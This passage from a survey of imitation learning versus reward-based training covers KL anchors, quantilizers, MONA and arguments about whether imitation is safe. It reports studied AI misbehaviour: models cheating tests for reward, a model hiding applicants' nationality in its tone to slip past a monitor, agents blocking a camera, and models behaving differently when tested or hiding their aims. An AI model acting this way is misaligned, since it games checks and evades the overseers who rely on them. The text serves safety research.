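In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that stopping early can make SFT look worse than it is. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 worked mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the model had improved little on other tasks and got worse on some. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on a science test. Weaker models gained less and tended to imitate the length of the reasoning rather than its substance. SFT also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning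 that the request had an educational purpose.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still finds that SFT generalizes less well than RL in models that handle images and text, and tries to close the gap by filtering the training examples. Together, these studies suggest that much of the difference Chu and colleagues found comes from what the model imitates and for how long, and less from the imitation loss itself.

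### A teacher that grades the student's own answers

Hou and colleagues' result suggests that a student learns best from answers close to what it would write itself. On-policy distillation takes this further by training the student on its own answers. The teacher, usually a larger language model, assigns a probability to every word in the student's answer. Training then makes the words the teacher rated highly more likely and the others less likely. The student learns in situations it reaches itself, as in DAgger, and gets a score for every word instead of a single reward at the end.

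With $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two agree and grows as the student gives answers that the teacher considers unlikely. Ordinary imitation minimises the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which grows when the student neglects answers that the teacher gives.

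The direction matters for the formula with two solutions, (1,0) and (0,1). Suppose the teacher gives each solution half the time and the student must predict the two variables separately. Ordinary imitation teaches the student to set each variable to 1 with probability 0.5, so its answer is wrong half the time. If the loss is computed on the student's own answers instead, any chance of producing (1,1) or (0,0) makes the loss infinite. The best student then always gives the same one of the two solutions and loses the teacher's variety.

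A classical solver can't easily act as this kind of teacher, because it doesn't assign probabilities to answers. NICO's first stage comes close, since its exhaustive search labels moves from tours that the network helped produce.

### Anchoring a model to its starting point

Optimization after imitation can destroy good habits and exploit a flawed reward. A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

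$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Jiang and colleagues' second stage includes such a penalty. NICO's second stage has no fixed anchor and hardly needs one, because tour length is an exact objective.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^\star(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $R(y) = \beta \log\big(Z\,\pi^\star(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$ turns the quantity to maximise into

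$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star).$$

The divergence is never negative and is zero only at $\pi = \pi^\star$, so $\pi^\star$ is the optimum. Anchored reinforcement learning therefore has the same goal as on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the starting model reweighted by reward. T2T's guided steps have the same form, with the network's prediction in place of $\pi_0$.

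Suppose a model has learned to program by imitation, and its reward is the number of tests passed out of four. It usually writes a clumsy program that passes one test. Sometimes it writes a better one that passes two. Very rarely, it cheats in a way that has no real value but makes all four tests count as passed.

| $\beta$ | Clumsy program | Better program | Cheat | Average reward | Average real value |
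|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 1.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 3.92 | 0.07 |

The model keeps its teacher's clumsy habits when $\beta$ is large and cheats almost every time when $\beta$ is small. The real value peaks at an intermediate $\beta$, but the reward keeps rising as $\beta$ falls, so a designer who watches only the reward can't tell when to stop lowering $\beta$.

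The anchor also depends on what the model imitated. If the starting model cheated 5% of the time, wrote clumsy programs 85% of the time and wrote better ones 10% of the time, $\beta = 1$ would raise cheating to 47% instead of 1.7%. If the starting model never cheated, no value of $\beta$ would introduce the cheat, but a language model rarely gives any answer a probability of exactly zero.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

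In this example, some value of $\beta$ improves on the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful.

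A calculation shows why the KL penalty gives so little protection. Suppose the chance that the starting model's answer has an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that errors above a million occur once in a trillion answers. A new policy gives such answers once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least 1,000, yet the divergence is only

$$0.001 \ln\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-12}} + 0.999 \ln 0.999 \approx 0.02.$$

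If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, answers this rare would have errors of only about 28, and the same change would add about 0.03 to the average reward. In the heavy-tailed case, moving to even rarer answers increases the reward much faster than the penalty, so $Z$ is infinite and the optimum $\pi^\star$ does not exist, however large the fixed $\beta$ is.

Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of actual reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They warn that the errors of future rewards may be heavy-tailed, as many real-world quantities are. A reward with a maximum, such as the number of tests passed, can't have this problem, although too small a $\beta$ can still ruin the result, as it does in the table. In the calculation, the new policy made the rare answers a billion times more likely. A quantilizer, which samples from the best-scoring fraction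 of a trusted model's answers, would prevent this because it limits how much more likely any answer can become.

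## What this implies for safe training design

A KL anchor or a quantilizer keeps a model close to a trusted one, so the trusted model limits how safe the result can be. Because the trusted model is usually trained by imitation, a designer needs to know how much safety imitation provides by itself and when training on an objective would be safer.

### Why imitation might be safer

Imitation gives a model no reward for exploiting flaws in the objective that its demonstrator (the solver, person or other model it copies) left alone. People also know the demonstrator already, so they can roughly predict what a model that imitates it well will do.

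*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this reasoning to advanced AI trained to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, and training pushes it to imitate them well. This argument covers extinction, not the ordinary harm that people do. It also assumes that the system imitates people well in the situations that matter.

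### A student that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a student for situations where its imitation might be poor. The student keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and weights them by how well they have predicted the demonstrator's actions so far. At each step it uses only the leading candidates. A candidate belongs to this set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it. After a history $h$, the student takes action $a$ with the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it:

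$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi_h^\alpha} \pi(a \mid h).$$

These minimums can add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the student hands the decision to the demonstrator.

Suppose two models of a driver are still plausible. On a dry road, both give braking a 90% probability and swerving 10%, so the student uses those probabilities and never asks. On ice, one model still gives braking 90%, but the other gives it 20%. The student then brakes with probability 20%, swerves with probability 10% and asks with probability 70%.

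The main theorem limits how much more likely a bad event becomes when the student takes over. Let $p$ be the probability of the event within $t$ steps if the demonstrator makes every decision. Let $w$ be the student's initial weight on the true model of the demonstrator, $|A|$ the number of possible actions, and $s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}(24/w + 12)$. The probability that the event happens under the student, while the true model stays among the leading candidates, is at most

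$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log \dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}.$$

The true model stays among the leading candidates throughout with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. Another theorem shows that requests for help become rare over time.

These results require the true model to be one of the candidates, and the designer has to set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$. The main theorem also requires the world to respond to an action the same way regardless of who took it. Unlike earlier guarantees such as DAgger's, these results don't require a world that restarts after each attempt.

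The bound is far too loose to use as a safety figure. In a favourable case with two actions, 100 steps, $w = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, it falls below 1 only if $p$ is less than about $10^{-9200}$. The true model also has up to a 1% chance of dropping out of the leading set, and the bound doesn't cover that case.

The student did much better than this in a simulation. It chose restaurants for a travel agency's three clients, who would quit if the choices clearly didn't match their tastes. There were 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a restaurant. The student asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. The true model was among the half-million candidates, as the theorem requires, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this condition is often unrealistic.

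If the demonstrator is a solver, asking for help just means running it, which is easier than keeping a person available.

### Why imitation might not be safe

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that imitation could itself produce a dangerous planner. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well has probably learned some planning process, but is unlikely to have learned exactly the human one. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Such a planner could pursue goals that nobody intended. In the post's comments, Krueger adds that supervised learning has no built-in incentive to influence the world, but that this can create a false sense of security.

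Krueger is very unsure how much this matters and lists some reasons it might not. Mistakes in copying a person may be fairly harmless, and designers could restrict the model so that it can't learn to plan.

Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning and unlimited planning are easy to tell apart. Even people's most careful work looks nothing like seizing control of the world to make sure a task succeeds. A student that had learned unlimited planning would therefore predict its training data badly, and training would correct it. A student could also learn to plan like a human in most situations and without limits in a few, but this would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data.

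This reply is convincing for situations like those in the training data, but weaker for new ones, where two planning processes that agree on all the past data may diverge. The satisfiability networks described earlier are evidence against Krueger's starting point, since they learned a solver's answers without learning its procedure. But they were small and were trained only on final answers, whereas a language model trains on a great deal of written human reasoning.

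Errors outside the training distribution don't require a planner at all, as the routing networks that did badly on much larger problems show.

New situations also weaken the KL anchor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an ideal imitator that considers every possible program as a model of the demonstrator and favours short ones. One such program acts like the demonstrator until something unprecedented happens, then maximizes reward. It fits all the past data as well as the true model does, so the imitator can't rule it out. If the switch takes 200 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives this program at least $2^{-200}$ times the weight of the version without it.

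A reinforcement learning model that follows the program therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 200 bits over its lifetime. Over a million actions, that averages 0.0002 bits per action, which would look like a very tight anchor. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events keep occurring for the first time. When Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral-8x7B with an anchor, it exploited the same failure to rule out simple behaviour, with bad but not catastrophic results.

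One proposal is to use the student that asks for help as the anchor. For each action, this student uses the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model, so it gives zero probability to any action that one of those models rules out. The ideal version of the student requires too much computation to run, so the proposal could not be tested.

Imitation also limits what a system can do. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A program trained only to imitate human players would probably not have chosen it. Designers are therefore tempted to add reinforcement learning after imitation, but the safety argument for pure imitation does not cover the resulting system.

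### Training on an objective when answers can be checked

If a program can check every one of a model's answers, people can rely on those answers without trusting the model. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, far more than anyone could read in the days after its release. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected the proof to stand. By then, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, but several without one had.

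Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, again with Lean versions. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand. Both cases are evidence for relying on a checker, but they don't show which training signal produced the models' abilities.

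A model trained on a checker's verdicts is rewarded for anything the checker accepts, including a false proof that passes because of a bug. Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses, and he wants them fixed urgently, though he sees no sign of this happening yet. Small checkers, like those for satisfiability refutations, have less of this risk.

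Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. This is manageable for a famous conjecture, which takes few lines to state, but much harder for a large program, whose specification can be long and may omit something important.

### Limiting how far a model can optimize

Many objectives have no such checker, so designers may prefer to limit optimization instead. A quantilizer, mentioned in the previous section, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of a base policy's answers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's bound on the harm this can do. A quantilizer $Q$ can't make any answer $y$ more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base policy $D$. If $c(y) \ge 0$ is the harm that the answer causes, then

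$$\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y D(y)\,c(y).$$

If the base policy's expected harm is 0.001 and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only if all the harmful answers are in the top 1%, which could happen if they are the ones that exploit the score.

Choosing the best of $N$ answers has a similar bound, because it makes any answer at most $N$ times as likely. Choosing the best of eight can therefore raise expected harm at most eightfold. But if a model trains on its own best-of-eight answers for five rounds, and each round copies them perfectly, the bound rises to $8^5 = 32{,}768$. The bound also compounds if a model quantilizes each step of a long task separately, by a factor of up to $1/q$ per step, whereas quantilizing complete plans applies that factor only once.

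Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out when a quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee. Carey splits an answer's real value into the measured score and a part the score omits. The demonstrations have to be adequate, meaning the omitted part can't be too bad on average across them.

| What the score omits | Approach with the best guarantee |
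|---|---|
| Unlimited harm but limited benefit | Quantilizer |
| Limited harm but unlimited benefit | Pure imitation or full optimization |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Pure imitation |

The last row is the least obvious. Suppose half the demonstrations do a million units of hidden harm and the other half do a million units of hidden good, so they cancel out on average. If the harmful half scores slightly higher, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ picks only from that half. Imitation draws equally from both halves, so the harm and good still cancel out on average.

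Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. Reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three. For example, a walking robot that was rewarded for leaning forward did so and fell over. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the robot task with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. They learned by copying the top-scoring demonstrations, so a small $q$ left little to learn from. With $q = 0.01$, the robot had only 38 of its 3,835 demonstrations to copy.

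### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit optimization in a different way. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximize its own reward plus expected later rewards:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ discounts the future. An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later score easier to exploit. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the sum over the future with an overseer's judgement:

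$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn 1 point, whether they are trivial or thorough. The program earns another point if the tests are trivial, because it passes them all, but only 0.6 points if they are thorough, because it passes 60% of them. Ordinary training therefore rewards trivial tests more, by 2 points to 1.6. MONA gives both kinds of test 1 point, so it doesn't favour the trivial ones.

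Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write simple tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier steps.

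In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but described the same finances as needing "careful consideration" when the applicant was English. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality. With MONA, this change had no effect, and the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

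The third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. Agents that optimized over many steps used one block to obstruct the camera, then pushed both into the hole for a double reward, but MONA agents did not do this.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The model again learned to encode nationality, this time in a form the frozen copy picked up. An overseer should therefore judge whether a step looks good without seeing how it turns out.

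MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, such as a program that hard-codes the expected test results. It also doesn't stop a model from misleading the overseer about the current step. A model trained this way could go beyond imitation, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of it. But it would probably miss strategies that no overseer can appreciate in advance, like AlphaGo's surprising move. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They developed it for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

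### Catching errors after training

Designers can also accept that a network will make mistakes and stop those mistakes from doing damage. The simplest way is to check every answer and run a solver whenever the check fails. Suppose a network takes 0.01 seconds per formula, a check takes 0.001 seconds and a satisfiability solver takes 2 seconds. If the network solves 90% of formulas, the average time is 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.211 seconds, and every answer is as reliable as the solver's own. But if half the formulas are unsatisfiable and the network can't produce refutations, the solver has to handle that half plus 10% of the rest. That is 55% of all formulas, and the average time rises to 1.11 seconds.

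Fallbacks can also work inside an algorithm. Sambharya and Stellato describe "safeguarded" optimizers, in which a network proposes each update to an answer. If the proposal fails a test of progress, the program uses a classical algorithm's update instead. This can preserve the classical algorithm's guarantee of eventually reaching a solution, though not within any particular number of steps.

Where no check exists, a designer can still estimate how often a network fails. If it makes no errors on 10,000 new instances, its true error rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Instances used in training don't count towards this, because the network may have fitted their peculiarities. Sambharya and Stellato use PAC-Bayes theory, which can draw on training instances because it charges for how much the network learned from them. A standard form of the bound is

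$$R \;\le\; \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}},$$

and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\hat R$ is the error rate on $N$ training instances and $R$ is the true rate. Training produces a distribution $P$ over the network's parameters instead of a single setting, and $P_0$ is a distribution that the designer fixes beforehand. With 10,000 instances, a divergence of 50, $\delta = 0.01$ and an observed error rate of 1%, the bound is about 6.5%.

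Sambharya and Stellato train their networks to minimize such a bound. In several tasks, the guaranteed performance of a learned optimizer was better than the measured performance of the same method without learning. For classical algorithms, their statistical guarantees were also much tighter than worst-case guarantees, which must cover instances that almost never occur.

A statistical guarantee, like any test score, holds only for instances from the same source as the data used to establish it. If a hospital buys a new scanner, it has to collect new evidence.

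### Four questions for choosing a design

The answers to four questions narrow down the choice.

1. Is the objective exact? If it is, more optimization is safe as long as the code that computes it is correct. If it is a proxy, designers should limit optimization and judge the results by a measure that training did not use.
2. Can a program check each answer? If it can, it should check every answer in use, with a fallback for failures. The training signal then affects speed and success rate, but not correctness.
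3. How good is the solver? Imitation is a quick way to learn from a nearly optimal solver. If the solver is weaker, training on the objective can improve on it, but with a proxy objective the improvement may not be real.
4. How far will use depart from training? If the instances are similar, a test on new ones is good evidence. If they aren't, designers should train on the new kind of instance where they can, and otherwise let the network hand unfamiliar cases to the solver or a person.

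| Question | Travelling salesman | Satisfiability | Registration | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact objective? | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Checkable answers? | Validity and length, but not optimality | Yes, with an assignment or a refutation | Folds, but not anatomy | Formal proofs fully, programs partly, advice hardly at all |
| Good solver? | Nearly optimal | Exact, but sometimes slow | Good, without guarantees | None, only people and other models |
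| Departure from training? | Size and layout | Size and type of formula | Scanner, patients and labelling rules | Large and unpredictable |

For the travelling salesman problem, the safest way to use a network is to compare its tour with one from a short LKH run and keep the shorter, so the network never makes the result worse. Designers can train the network in two stages, as ResizeCO does, by imitation and then on tour length. Since LKH is so fast, they should first check whether they need a network.

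In satisfiability, a network fits best inside a sound solver, where designers can train it on measured search effort without risking wrong answers.

Image registration is harder because imitating the solver and training on its objective both depend on the same proxy. A hospital can run the solver itself if it doesn't need a network's speed. If it uses a network, it could reject deformations with folds, rerun those image pairs with the solver, and have experts mark matching landmarks on a sample of scans whenever the scanner changes.

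A language-model assistant needs different training designs for different tasks. Training directly on the objective suits formal proofs if people check the statements being proved. For programs, tests are only a proxy, so designers should keep some tests out of training and prevent the model from earning credit for weakening its own tests, as MONA does. For advice, where a program can check very little, imitating good answers and then optimizing to a limited extent is more cautious. If the model is unsure about an action that would be hard to undo, it should ask a person, as the student does in the travel agency example.

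### Where the comparison with solvers breaks down

Concorde's labels come with a proof that they are optimal, but demonstrations from a person or a model don't. People make systematic mistakes, disagree with one another and can't always say what they were trying to achieve. A designer can't have a person solve a million new instances to see where the student goes wrong, or measure how far the person's answer is from the best one. Demonstrations from a model can also pass on traits unrelated to the task, as in subliminal learning.

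Tests are also less informative about a capable language model, which might notice that it is being tested and behave differently. The statistical guarantees above assume that a model treats test and real instances alike. A routing network can't tell them apart, so its test results are good evidence about similar instances in use.

Cohen and Hutter discuss an extreme version of this concern, in which a hidden planner inside a student imitates people well during training and pursues its own goals afterwards. They consider this implausible for pure imitation, for two reasons. First, nothing in the training data would teach the planner that its actions affect anything beyond the current prediction. Second, the student would also need a part that computes what a human would do. A planner that only passed on that part's output would not improve accuracy, so training would tend to gradually remove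 it.

This argument depends on the loss rewarding nothing but accurate imitation. It doesn't cover a model that is later trained by reinforcement learning with a flawed reward, such as the model in Anthropic's experiment that reasoned about hiding its aims. For such a model, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence unless the developers can make the test indistinguishable from real use or keep checking the model's work after release.
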